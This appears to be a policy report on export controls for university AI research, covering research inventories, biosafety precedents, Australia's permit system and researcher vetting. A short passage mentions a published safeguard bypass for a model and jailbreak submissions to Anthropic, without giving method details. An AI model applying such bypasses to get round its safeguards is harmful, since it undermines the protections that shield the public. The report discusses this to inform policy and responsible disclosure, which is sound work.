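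**Unpublished methods** matter because, as the bureau observed, secret advances in algorithms had let companies get more capability from the same computing power. But nobody can write a precise entry for a technique that has not been invented, a problem the Australian department could not solve for Thom. A method may also be only a few lines long and easy to pass on in conversation. Because the open research exemption exempts work meant for publication, a rule could mainly catch methods that universities develop with companies or defence agencies.

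**Test results** can also be sensitive. The Amazon report of June 2026 evaluated a model's safeguards and included a working bypass. Universities do a lot of this testing. A rule could define a bypass fairly well, as a method of getting a named model to perform a named dangerous task. Stopping a bypass from spreading is harder because it may fit in a single paragraph.

Controls on test results could also hinder the people trying to fix flaws in AI models. After the June order, Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. If researchers needed a permit to tell a foreign developer about a flaw, some would not report it. Any AI entry on a control list would need an exemption like the one Wassenaar's members added for disclosing software vulnerabilities.

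Know-how is the hardest to control and perhaps the most valuable. A researcher who has run large training jobs knows which failures to expect and how to recover from them, and takes that knowledge to the next employer. A government can refuse a visa or forbid particular work for a foreign military, but it cannot easily separate what a doctoral student learned about a controlled model from the rest of the degree. An order like the one in June, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff, would be especially disruptive in a university department that recruits internationally.

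### Computing power or use

Developers can calculate whether they exceed a computing threshold. A university can usually establish quickly that it is far below the threshold, and officials don't have to guess what a researcher intends. But the threshold only measures the amount of computing used, and a model's danger can depend on other things.

More efficient training lets later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more models over time. It also misses narrow models. The bureau justified its 2025 rule partly by describing a model that, after training on chemical or biological data, might help novices design weapons. Yet Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold. The threshold counts only training operations, so a modest model gets no extra scrutiny if it is run on a problem for weeks.

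A rule based on use can cover such projects whatever their size, for example by naming the design of pathogens, the writing of software exploits or the steering of weapons. But such rules are hard to draft. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began to require licences for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule applied only to software that had a graphical interface for picking out examples and met several other technical conditions, so a researcher's program that did the same job from a command line was not covered.

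China drafted its entries much more broadly. In August 2020 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology added speech synthesis, interfaces that understand spoken commands, automated exam marking, recommendation systems that learn from users' data and other kinds of AI to the catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. At the time, the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose main attraction is its recommendations. These are ordinary topics in computer science, and the entries have no performance threshold. Read literally, they could require a Chinese university to get a licence before sending an unpublished speech-synthesis method to a partner in Paris.

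Even a careful description of a harmful use may also cover protective work, because the two can be the same until the last step. An attacker trying to break into a program looks for the same flaws that a defender wants to repair. A request to build a complete attack on a power grid is still different from a request to check one's own code, so Cody goes too far in concluding that no real difference exists between offensive and defensive use of a tool like Fable 5. But many requests fall between the two, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some of these that are probably harmless. A government that wrote a broad entry on cyber research would similarly restrict some harmless work at universities.

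It is still better to control university research by its intended use than by training compute, since a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary science misses almost everything universities do. A regulator could combine the two for particular subjects, as the 2023 US executive order did with its lower threshold for biological models. Such a rule would cover Evo 2, but it would also cover models meant for vaccines or crop breeding, so it would work better as a trigger for review than as a ban.

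Reviewers could then assess how much the result adds to what anyone can already obtain. The January 2025 rule used a version of this test when it exempted models less capable than the best open ones, and Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks after the June order. Under such a test, a university could freely share an unpublished program that finds software flaws if a downloadable model finds the same ones, but would have to apply for a permit if the program found many that public models missed. Somebody would have to run the comparison and repeat it as public models improved. Few universities could do this alone, and the 2025 rule gave the technical work to the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

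## Making an inventory of a university's AI research

A university can't judge whether an AI project is sensitive if it doesn't know the project exists. Permit offices hear only from people who apply, which leaves out researchers who don't think the law concerns them. An inventory, a record of which projects may be sensitive and who has access to them, avoids this problem. The university asks every AI group a few questions, then looks closely at the small number whose answers suggest a risk.

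### Who declares, and when

The lead researcher is the obvious person to declare a project because they know it best. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used a similar argument when it made universities identify their own dangerous biology research, writing in its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) that institutions "are most familiar with the life sciences research conducted in their facilities". But the lead researcher also has the most to lose from a delay, so other offices should collect some of the same information.

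| Moment | Who else sees the project | What the university can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or contract application | Research office | The sponsor and any limits on publication |
| Hiring | Personnel office | Who will get access and whether they need a permit |
| Computing allocation | Managers of the computing cluster | Student and unfunded projects |
| Before release of a paper, code or weights | A reviewer | Results that nobody expected at the start |

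A doctoral student might spend a summer adapting an open model to find flaws in the software that runs water pumps. With no grant application or new hires, nobody outside the group hears of the project until the student requests computing time. If the student rents GPUs from a cloud company instead, the university doesn't learn of the project until the release check. That check matters because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. It also has to be quick, because a researcher who expects to wait a month may post the files without it.

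The lead researcher should also update the declaration when the project changes. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) already requires American biologists to tell their federal funder if a project's aims, key staff or institutions change.

### What the record contains and who reads it

A record can fit on one page. The researcher describes the project's purpose in a sentence or two, names the sponsor, and lists any unpublished weights, data or methods that might matter, along with where the group keeps them. The record does not include the items themselves.

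The record also needs the names of people with access. Some permits depend on their citizenship, but recording it raises the discrimination concern that came up in Thom's review. In February 2026 somebody asked the regulator, the Australian Department of Defence, whether universities had to check the nationality of staff who had declared that they used listed technology. The department gave no clear yes or no, and replied that complying with the law "may include adopting best-practice compliance frameworks". A university could reasonably ask about citizenship only where a project holds listed technology that the research exemption does not cover.

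Reviewers should add their decision, its date and the reason to the inventory. The Australian Department of Defence advises universities to keep records even when they rely on an exception to the permit rules. If a project is exempt because the group will publish everything, a note of that reason helps staff see that the exemption may no longer apply when a new sponsor later wants a veto over publication.

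The American biology policy requires a review body of at least five people who know the subject and have no conflict of interest. A panel reviewing AI research would need somebody who trains models, an export control officer and people who understand the fields where the research could be used, such as cybersecurity or microbiology. Small universities could share a panel.

Yearly renewal is a sensible default. The Australian Department of Defence tells exporters not to rely on its assessments after 12 months, or after circumstances change. American review bodies must check each approved biology project at least once a year.

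Few people should see the whole inventory. Researchers need their own entries and the panel needs every entry, while a head of department usually needs only totals. The government needs the sensitive entries and perhaps a count of the rest. The American policy tells funders to treat universities' reports on biology research done without federal money as proprietary business information where appropriate, which gives companies less reason to object to the reporting.

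### What happened when biologists did this

In March 2012 the US government told federal agencies to review the biology research they funded for work that others could misuse. Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, explained the method to university administrators on behalf of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Reviewers first checked whether a project used any of 15 listed microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. If it did, they checked for seven effects, such as helping the microbe to spread. After these two checks, they made the difficult judgement of whether somebody could directly misuse the results to do widespread harm.

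From September 2015 universities had to do this sorting too. OSTP had considered widening the scope to include computer experiments on the listed agents, but 11 of the 18 comments on the idea were in favour of keeping the proposed scope or narrowing it. OSTP stayed with the 15 agents because the task would be new to many institutions.

Duke University had started earlier and looked at far more research. Its biosafety committee considered possible misuse whenever it reviewed work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. Thomann (2012), in *Duke University Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)*, described three cases:

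- In 2006 a researcher planned to add genes that might make a bacterium more harmful, in order to study urinary infections. After training, the researcher explained how the laboratory would recognise and handle a dangerous strain.
- In 2007 a researcher planned to use a modified virus to carry part of the tetanus toxin into animals' nerve cells. The committee raised the possibility of misuse, and the researcher replaced the toxin with a harmless marker gene.
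- Also in 2007, a federal grant officer worried about a plan to grow dengue virus in fruit fly cells. The committee found no meaningful risk, and the work went ahead unchanged.

In the first two cases the researchers' forms covered laboratory safety but not misuse. Thomann concluded that investigators were "not fully ready" to identify work that could be misused themselves, that the reviews took modest effort, and that their benefit was "plausible but unproven". Thomann had little reason to understate the benefits of Duke's own system. Three cases from one university can't show how many dangerous projects a review would catch, but in the tetanus case the review made the project safer without stopping it.

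The government's next version, published in 2024, raised the number of listed agents and toxins from 15 to 91, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members that they would have to assess projects at the proposal stage and throughout the research.

Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and administrators discussed the new rules. Participants could not tell what words such as "directly" and "reasonably" covered. One pointed out that people at their university changed which hosts ordinary laboratory microbes could infect "all the time", so reviewing every case would be a lot of work. Participants wanted a list of agents because it gives clear guidance, but they feared that researchers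 would assume anything off the list was safe. The workshop took place before the rules were due to start, so it is evidence only of what practitioners expected.

The 2024 policy was never tested in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

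NIH required everyone it funded to review their current research by 30 June 2025 and report any "dangerous gain-of-function" work, which makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous. It also searched its own grants. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis, reported that NIH suspended more than 40 awards as a result, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and marked another 172 for possible suspension. The group describes the projects as basic science, but it is not neutral, because it wants the research to continue. Still, tuberculosis laboratories are unlikely to do about half of the country's most dangerous biology, so the definition probably covered routine work on the disease.

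The policy of July 2026 replaced the list of agents with a list of outcomes, such as making a microbe resistant to treatment. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might produce one of these outcomes, and a university official certifies the application under penalty of law. A federal panel examines the projects that might do so, and may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false "no". Even some scientists who want stricter rules fear the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies, so there are no results yet.

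The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even if a model designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The prohibition can apply once researchers plan to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor this area. Until that happens, a university that wants to know whether anyone on campus is training a model to design viruses will have to find out for itself.

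### Registers of people, money and agreements

Governments also make universities report foreign ties. The main American rule, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) of January 2021, led to standard forms on which researchers applying for federal money disclose their funding and other support, foreign and domestic. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) lists six agencies that had adopted the forms by February 2026, although NIH had postponed using them until May. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a research security programme that includes training in export controls. Five years after the memorandum, agencies had still not put into effect the requirement to certify these programmes.

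These forms could show that a professor has a paid post in Shenzhen, but not that the professor's group has unpublished code for steering drones. An AI inventory would record the code, and the two records would be most useful together.

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report their foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000. Since January 2026 they have filed these reports through a new government portal with a public dashboard. The State Department now helps to check the reports and "identify potential threats", according to Mayer Brown. AAU complains that the dashboard shows only cumulative totals, so a reader cannot tell whether a contract is still running. AAU represents the universities that have to file the reports, but its objection is sound, because a record without dates is of little use for deciding what to examine now.

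Australia has a register of agreements. Since 2020, state and local governments and public universities have had to notify the foreign ministry of arrangements with foreign governments, and with foreign universities that lack institutional autonomy. By December 2024 they had notified more than 18,000, of which about 13,000 were covered by the law, according to the Australian Department of Defence. More than a quarter of the notifications were unnecessary, which suggests that organisations over-report when they are unsure of a rule. Another 300 to 400 notifications arrived every month.

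Australia's register of foreign political influence has the opposite pattern. It relies on people to register themselves when they act for a foreign principal, and it had only 57 active registrants in late 2024. Public universities are generally exempt. The register alone can't show whether few people do such work or many who do it fail to register.

The American proposal to track researchers after they left, which Congress did not enact, would have taken record-keeping further. According to Mayer Brown, it would have covered university employees who worked on Pentagon grants related to listed dual-use items. Universities would have had to assess these employees, follow their later work, and report to the Commerce Department if they worked with designated foreign entities. The researchers would also have had to report for a set period.

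The proposal addressed a real risk, but a university has little power over someone who now works in another country, and the researchers who most needed monitoring would have had the most reason not to reply. A check when researchers leave would take less work. The university can end their access, record which unpublished items they worked on, and remind them that export law still applies.

### Screening 400 projects

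Suppose that a university has 400 AI projects and that two are truly sensitive. Each lead researcher fills in a form that takes 30 minutes, which is the longest time the Australian regulator expects its own compliance checklist to take. The forms therefore cost 200 staff hours. Assume also that the form catches 80 per cent of sensitive projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. The expected number of flagged projects is

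(2 × 0.8) + (398 × 0.1) = 1.6 + 39.8 = 41.4.

So the panel receives about 41 projects, and on average fewer than two of them are sensitive. At three hours per project, its review takes another 124 hours. If the form catches each sensitive project independently, there is a 36 per cent chance that it misses at least one of the two.

These error rates are assumptions, but the result does not depend much on their exact values. When almost every project is harmless, even a low false alarm rate produces far more flags than there are real cases.

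A narrower first question would reduce the work, much as the short list of agents did in biology. The university could begin with a five-minute question: does the project involve steering vehicles, breaking into software, designing microbes or toxins, or results that a sponsor can keep secret? Suppose that 60 groups answer yes, including both sensitive ones, and only they fill in the long form. Staff time then falls to 63 hours and the number of flagged projects to about seven.

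| Screen | Hours on forms | Projects flagged | Sensitive ones among them | Chance of catching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form for all 400 | 200 | 41.4 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Short question first | 63 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Short question misses a tenth of sensitive projects | 63 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Long form wrongly flags 30% of the harmless projects that remain | 63 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 64% |

The last two rows show two possible problems. The short question may miss a sensitive project on a subject that nobody thought to name, which is the danger the biosafety officers saw in lists. The long form may also be less accurate on the remaining projects, because they resemble sensitive ones more closely than the average project does. Even then, the panel has less than half as much to read as it would without the short question.

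Random audits would find little at this scale. If the university used only the long form and audited a quarter of the unflagged projects, it would spend 270 hours reviewing about 90 projects. On average it would find one missed project every ten years. Audits might still make people answer more carefully, but a better way to find sensitive work would be to review projects on the named subjects whose leaders answered no.

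### How an inventory fails

The most likely failure is that researchers declare too little, and the inventory alone cannot reveal this. The gaps appear when someone compares the entries with other records and finds a large computing allocation, a contract or a paper that matches none of them. Another sign is a big engineering department that declares nothing. Heavy penalties may not help much, because researchers who do not recognise a risk will not declare it, as the early Duke cases suggest. Penalties might also lead cautious researchers to declare everything.

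Some inventories fill up without anybody reading them. The signs are flagged entries with no decision and advice that arrives after a research group has posted its model weights. An office that receives more declarations than it can read would do better to request them from fewer people than to send everyone an automatic acknowledgement.

Entries also go out of date quickly. If projects last three years on average, about 133 of the 400 end each year and others replace them, so about a third of an inventory that nobody updates is wrong after a year. Easy signs to check for are names of people who have left and renewals that repeat last year's answers word for word.

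Some projects become sensitive after being honestly recorded as not sensitive. A model may turn out to have an ability its makers did not expect, or a military sponsor may take over a civilian project. The American biology policy requires researchers to stop at once and report within 24 hours if their work may have become prohibited. For AI, the rule or the comparison with public models can also change. A government may add entries to its control list, or an improvement may put a program far ahead of public models it only matched last year. The university can therefore apply the first question to all its old entries whenever the criteria change. This makes it easy to find projects that were marked "not sensitive" but whose current descriptions match a named subject.

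A foreign intelligence service could also steal a good inventory to learn which few groups to target, who works in them and where they keep their files. Theft may leave no sign, though unusual downloads or a sudden run of fraudulent emails to the people on the list would be reasons for suspicion. The university can limit the damage by storing flagged entries separately, logging every reader and leaving out technical details.

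### What a university can do with the list before any licensing

The simplest use of an inventory is to find out what research exists. In the United States, it is hard to know how many privately funded biology projects wider rules would cover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. A university with an inventory could quickly count the projects that a proposed AI control would affect. The Australian steering group's check, by contrast, covered only published work.

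An inventory also prompts advice while a project is still easy to change. The Duke researcher who replaced a toxin gene with a marker did so at the planning stage. Without any government ban, an AI group could similarly decide before training to leave out hazardous data, or agree publication terms with a sponsor that keep the work within the research exemption.

Finally, the government can learn where the few sensitive projects are. If each of Australia's 44 universities had two, the national list would have 88 entries, few enough for a small office to know each one. Officials could warn those groups about theft attempts or help them secure their computers.

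Universities will supply such a list willingly only if they trust officials to use it in this way. NIH found the grants it suspended in 2025 through its own search, but a tuberculosis researcher who lost funding that year may hesitate to volunteer information about the next project. A government that wants honest declarations should decide and announce how it will use them before it asks for any.

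## Issuing licences and checking compliance

Officials can use an inventory to find sensitive AI projects, but they still have to decide who may receive the results and check whether researchers followed those decisions. Australia's permit office, DEC, already does both for listed technology and publishes figures every quarter.

### An application from start to finish

The navigation software group needs a permit for its Chinese member because section 10A covers supplies inside Australia. According to the Australian National University's *Defence export controls and your research*, a researcher there would first register on DEC's online portal as a user under the university's account.

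A researcher who is unsure can ask DEC for an assessment instead of a permit. The Australian Department of Defence's *DEC Compliance Session Response to Questions* (2025) describes an activity assessment, which determines whether the control list covers an item, and an in-principle assessment, which indicates whether DEC would probably grant a permit. DEC gives in-principle assessments only to people who have begun an application and, unlike the tax office, does not issue binding rulings in advance.

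DEC then considers the item, its destination, its end use and its end user. According to Thom, officials check that the parties are genuine, that the applicant has left nothing out, and that the stated use fits the end user's normal business. In the navigation case the code stays in Australia, so the useful questions are probably what the student's work involves, who pays for it, and where the student is likely to go afterwards.

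If DEC initially thinks a supply might harm the national interest, it consults other agencies, including the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The officials weigh the supply against twelve criteria in a 2013 regulation. They ask whether the technology could reach a country under sanctions, a country that would use it contrary to Australia's international commitments, or someone who would use it for serious human rights abuses. They also ask whether it could worsen a threat to peace, contribute to a war, or help mercenaries, terrorists or other criminals. Some criteria concern Australia's defence interests, its obligations to allies, its military capability, and how another government might react. Others concern the recipient's country, such as whether its strategic interests conflict with Australia's and whether it may be developing weapons of mass destruction. The last criterion is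 whether a refusal would hurt Australian industry and trade badly enough to damage security.

An application to share code with a Chinese student is a hard case under these criteria, because China's strategic interests conflict with Australia's in several ways. But the criteria list what officials must consider without setting any thresholds, so DEC can still approve the application if the code is only slightly better than what anyone can download, or if the student will see only part of it.

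Officials can approve an application, but only the defence minister can refuse one. This protects applicants from overcautious officials. It also makes refusing an application more work, because someone must prepare a case for the minister. Officials therefore have a reason to settle doubtful applications by asking for changes or letting the applicant withdraw. The minister decides every application that involves Israel, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Hear from the regulator* (2025).

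In Britain, the business and trade department decides licence applications after taking advice from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and, for sensitive computing, the National Cyber Security Centre. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss it, and applicants can appeal against a refusal, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

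The Australian Department of Defence's *Compliance* (2026) states that exporters cannot renew a permit, because officials want to judge each application on current conditions, and that they must apply again to add an end user. A company that sells the same sensor to the same customer every year can plan around this, but a research group that each year takes on a doctoral student from a country not on the favoured list has to apply every time, unless DEC agrees to a broader permit at the start.

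### What DEC decided in a year

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026) gives the results for July 2025 to June 2026. Permits for physical exports come under the Customs Act, and those for supplying technology come under the Defence Trade Controls Act.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 3,925 |
| Applications finalised, including some from the previous year | 4,479 |
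| Customs Act permits | 2,183 |
| Defence Trade Controls Act permits | 578 |
| Assessments of whether an item is controlled | 714 |
| Applications withdrawn, inactive or lapsed | 408 |
| Customs Act denials | 13 |
| In-principle applications not supported | 5 |
| Prohibition notices under the Defence Trade Controls Act | 0 |

DEC met its 15-day standard for 83 per cent of routine applications, which made up about 82 per cent of the total, and its 35-day standard for 88 per cent of sensitive or complex ones. Overall, it decided roughly 84 per cent on time. A third of applications under the Defence Trade Controls Act were late in 2018, but the two results are not directly comparable because the new figures also cover physical exports, with no separate rate for technology. DEC classed 6 per cent of applications as sensitive or complex in the first quarter and between 20 and 23 per cent in the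 other three. Exports are unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so DEC probably changed how it sorts applications.

DEC finalised 218 applications under the Act in 2017 and issued more than twice that many permits in 2025–26. The 2024 offences and better awareness may each explain part of the increase.

DEC also counts its dual-use permits by category. Computers had 2, while telecommunications and information security, which includes encryption, had 581. Sensors and lasers had 245, and navigation had 161. A permit that covers ten countries counts ten times, so the 581 may represent far fewer permits. The low number for computers is unsurprising because the list barely mentions AI. Code for steering a listed submersible would more likely appear under marine technology or navigation.

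DEC's count by destination lists 31 dual-use permits for China, 103 for Singapore and 48 for the United States. The Chinese permits suggest that officials do not treat a conflict of strategic interests as a bar. But the destination tables leave out permits for supplies inside Australia, which matter most to a university under section 10A. A permit for the Chinese member of the navigation group, for example, would not appear in them.

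The report does not list universities separately, so nobody outside the government can tell from it how many of the 578 permits they hold, how long they waited, or how many gave up. On the minister's instructions, the Australian Department of Defence has published more detail since 2024, but only about destinations and categories of goods. A count by type of applicant would be easy to add and would probably identify nobody if DEC kept its rule of hiding numbers below five.

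### Why there are so few refusals

Thirteen denials against 2,183 permits is a refusal rate of 0.6 per cent. The table has no line for applications that the minister refused under the Defence Trade Controls Act. The zero for prohibition notices does not cover these refusals, because the minister issues the notices under a separate power to forbid a supply.

Refusals may be rare because people with poor prospects don't apply, or because applicants drop a doubtful recipient or withdraw after a discouraging conversation. The 408 applications that applicants withdrew or allowed to lapse could include many such withdrawals. If DEC would have refused only one in ten of the 408, about 54 applications would have failed instead of 13. But applicants also withdraw because a contract fell through or because they turned out not to need a permit.

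The low rate could also mean that the system misses most of the transfers that worry the government, since a person who intends to pass a design to a hostile army has little reason to apply for a licence. In that case, officials spend their time checking applicants who are nearly all harmless.

The published figures cannot distinguish these explanations. Publishing a short list of reasons for withdrawal would help, as would anonymous summaries of decisions. The Australasian Research Management Society, which represents university research administrators, asked Tesch and Samuel for such summaries in 2023. It wanted them organised by list category, country and end use, and restricted to registered users if necessary. The society wanted to help universities judge which work needs a permit, but the summaries would also show what officials refuse.

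Foreign figures are of limited help here. Britain received 14,849 applications for standard individual licences in 2025, nearly four times Australia's total for all applications. It also received 444 for open individual licences, which allow repeated transfers under one approval. The UK government says that it missed its processing targets for the year as a whole while it moved to a new computer system, and that its published statistics were incomplete from early 2023 to early 2025. The American Bureau of Industry and Security has reported deemed export licences separately in its annual reports to Congress. Those figures are closer to what universities need, though many of the people covered work for companies.

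### The cryptography permit

Australia once tried to design a cryptography permit around the way researchers work. This is the closest precedent for licensing AI research because the control list entry was broad and most of the people it affected wanted to publish.

The entry covers devices that use encryption, their software, and the technical data for designing, producing and using them. In 2018 Thom described it as a negative list, which controls everything of a certain kind except what it exempts, so it probably covers more than other entries. One threshold is a secret key longer than 56 bits. Ordinary web traffic uses keys of at least 128 bits, so the threshold covers almost any modern system before the exemptions apply. Governments revised the shared international text in 2017 to make it clearer. According to the UK government's *Notice to exporters 2018/03* (2018), the revision turned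 the text into a list of what is controlled but was meant to keep the same scope.

Australian cryptographers could publish freely after the 2015 amendments, but they still had difficulty with the work that comes before publication. Two groups may exchange unfinished algorithms and code for months without knowing whether a paper will result, and in the meantime the material is neither public nor clearly in preparation for publication. Computerworld's *Security researchers call for changes to defence exports regime* reports that eight researchers, including Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne, explained this to Thom's review. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had singled out Australia for subjecting ordinary teaching and research to "unclear, potentially severe, export controls".

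DEC had responded before the review began. In February 2017 it announced a trial of two-step permits, according to WorldECR's *Australia trials new 'two-step' cryptography licences* (2017). The terms came out of a working group that included some of the cryptographers:

1. A university obtained a broad permit for cryptography research, which lasted a year and covered every country not under sanctions.
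2. Its researchers could then write to a foreign colleague first and notify DEC afterwards.
3. DEC used the notification to check whether the project had become sensitive. If it had, the researchers needed a second permit with terms written for that project.

So a cryptographer in Melbourne could send an untested voting protocol to a colleague in Brazil on the day they thought of it. Under an ordinary permit, the cryptographer would have had to name Brazil in an application and wait for approval.

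The University of Melbourne told Thom that its experience of the trial was "very positive to date". The cryptographers called the permits a reasonable improvement, but they still wanted an exemption and warned that the arrangement left them at risk "if there is a change of policy". In October 2018, Thom recommended that the department formally evaluate the trial and decide whether to continue it.

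The trial ended in December 2018, two months before the government published Thom's report. DEC replaced the University of Melbourne's general permission with a permit covering only Canada, Belgium and the United Kingdom, where Teague already had collaborators. Teague said the university received no warning or explanation. In iTnews' *Defence launches crackdown on Australian crypto research*, Teague described asking permission and waiting months for it as "unworkable in the context of an international, competitive scientific community".

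The department replied that it had not cancelled any university's permit. Computerworld's *Defence may reintroduce less-restrictive crypto research permits* quotes the department as saying that when a permit expires, it asks the applicant to name the countries involved so that it can assess the risk. This was accurate, but the trial's main benefit had been that researchers did not need to name countries in advance. iTnews' *Defence dumped unrestricted crypto research permits without warning* reports that the department declined to say why the trial had ended or whether it had consulted researchers.

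In February 2019 the Australian Department of Defence's *Initial Government Response* promised an internal review of the two-step permit that year. Tesch and Samuel later wrote that the department had carried out all of Thom's recommendations that did not need legislation, which would include the one on the permit. But there is no published evaluation and little sign that the permit returned. In October 2025 somebody asked DEC to add a tick box for cryptography to its assessment form, and DEC answered that its assessors already cover the subject.

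The wider research exemption of 2024 solved much of the original problem, but not for software. A group may still need a permit to send unreleased code to a foreign co-author if the entry covers it, and such code was a large part of what the cryptographers wanted to exchange.

If a government put a broad AI entry on its control list, a two-step permit would spare most university groups from applying for each new partner. It would suit methods, draft papers and ordinary training code, because a foreign colleague learns from these gradually and DEC has time to intervene. The government would still need to approve transfers of a dangerous model's weights or a hazardous dataset in advance, because the recipient would have a complete copy by the time officials read the notification.

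The trial is good evidence that universities will accept notification, but it is poor evidence about security because the department published no count of permits, notifications or second permits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a notification ever revealed a risky project. The episode also shows that a permit gives little protection when its terms are set only by policy. Researchers who plan three-year projects need the terms in a regulation, or at least a promise of several months' notice before the terms change.

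### Deciding who gets access

A licensing office also needs a way to judge the recipient. Governments have used nationality, institutional affiliation and individual vetting, sometimes in combination.

Nationality is the easiest test to apply because it requires only a passport. Section 10A and American deemed export law both use it, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models took it to an extreme by excluding every foreign national. But a passport is weak evidence of whom somebody works for.

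Canada restricts funding by affiliation instead. Since May 2024 its federal research funders have refused grants for work that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with or funded by any of about 100 listed institutions. Most are Chinese universities and institutes with military or state security links, and some are in Iran and Russia. The rule applies to Canadian citizens too. It covers only current ties, so researchers can become eligible by ending them. This is fairer to people who studied at a listed university before they knew it mattered, but it also makes the rule easier to evade.

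Britain vets people individually through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Foreign postgraduates and researchers in designated subjects, which include computer science and AI at research level, must get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. Officials look at the person's studies, publications, funding and planned research. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

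The Netherlands has been preparing a law that would also rely on individual checks. Under a draft opened for comment in 2025, the government would screen researchers and some master's students before they work in designated sensitive fields.

The tests sometimes give different results for the same person. Each person in this table wants to join an AI project that has produced listed dual-use code, and the Australian university has registered for the exemptions.

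| Person | Australia (section 10A) | Canada (federal grants) | Britain (ATAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen with a post at a listed Chinese defence university | No permit | No grant | Exempt |
| Chinese citizen who left that university last year | Permit | Grant possible | Vetting |
| Iranian student with no military ties | Permit | Grant possible | Vetting |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the country concerned | No permit | Depends on current ties | No visa needed, so no vetting |

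The Canadian citizen is the most worrying of the four, but only the Canadian rule affects this person. The Iranian student is the least worrying, yet faces an obstacle under two of the three rules. Each rule was meant to address only part of the problem. Canada's controls money, Britain's controls entry to the country, and Australia's controls the technology itself.

Individual vetting can in principle treat all four sensibly, but it is slow and depends on what officials can find out about someone from a country that will not help them. It can also expand quickly. The Foreign Office rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, against 13 in 2016, according to figures the Guardian obtained, partly because Britain had extended ATAS from students to researchers in 2021. The 2022 total is much higher than the number of transfers that Australia's permit system refused in another year.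 These figures alone do not show whether Britain was stopping spies or turning away good scientists.

AI companies face the same choice. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American AI laboratories should vet staff according to risk, to protect national security while still recruiting the best researchers from abroad. They published it about a week after the government lifted the order that had shut out Anthropic's foreign employees.

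A company can require checks as a condition of employment, but a university admits so many students that it could hardly vet everybody who studies machine learning. Only people on sensitive projects need vetting. Suppose that Australia's universities had 88 sensitive AI projects, two for each university, with ten people on each. If those 880 people stayed three years on average, officials would need to vet about 300 newcomers a year, which a small office could manage. Checking citizens as well would close the gap in the first row of the table and remove much of the objection about discrimination.

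### How DEC checks compliance

In 2018 the Department of Defence told Thom that it could not properly monitor compliance with the Defence Trade Controls Act or investigate suspected breaches. It could demand particular information and documents, but its powers to enter premises applied only to members of the treaty scheme with the United States, and it wanted to extend them to everyone the Act regulates.

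Universities Australia and the Australian Academy of Science objected that this would give the department "warrantless search and seizure powers". Thom agreed that the department needed more power but recommended the standard provisions that many Australian regulators use, which let an inspector enter a building only with the occupier's consent or a warrant. Thom thought these provisions would add little to the burden on universities, since they would create no new records to keep. Requiring consent or a warrant answers the objection, though universities would still have to spend time on each inspection.

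The government supported the recommendation, but it was one of five that required legislation and made no progress. Tesch and Samuel blamed the pandemic, universities' fear of overreach, uncertainty about how the whole government would protect critical technology, and less concern at the time about the gaps. In December 2023 they called for the powers again as a priority. The Australian Federal Police still investigated possible breaches, but Tesch and Samuel wanted DEC to investigate them itself and then pass cases to government lawyers or prosecutors. The Australian Border Force, which already investigates illegal exports of goods, offered to help.

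DEC has developed checks that rely mostly on cooperation. From November 2025 it tested a self-assessment, in which each permit holder receives a checklist about its own permit, and then extended it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Compliance what you need to know* (2026) describes two further levels of checking. DEC may ask a holder to take part in a desktop review, and it selectively inspects organisations in person, for example those that export high-risk items. People who suspect they have broken the rules can report themselves, and DEC says its response will be proportionate.

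In one of the department's examples, a permit holder demonstrated goods to representatives of a foreign country over Microsoft Teams. The goods had a valid permit, but DEC found that the demonstration had supplied technology abroad without one, and it sent a warning letter. A university research group with a permit to ship a prototype could easily make the same mistake by sharing its design files on screen during a call with the buyer.

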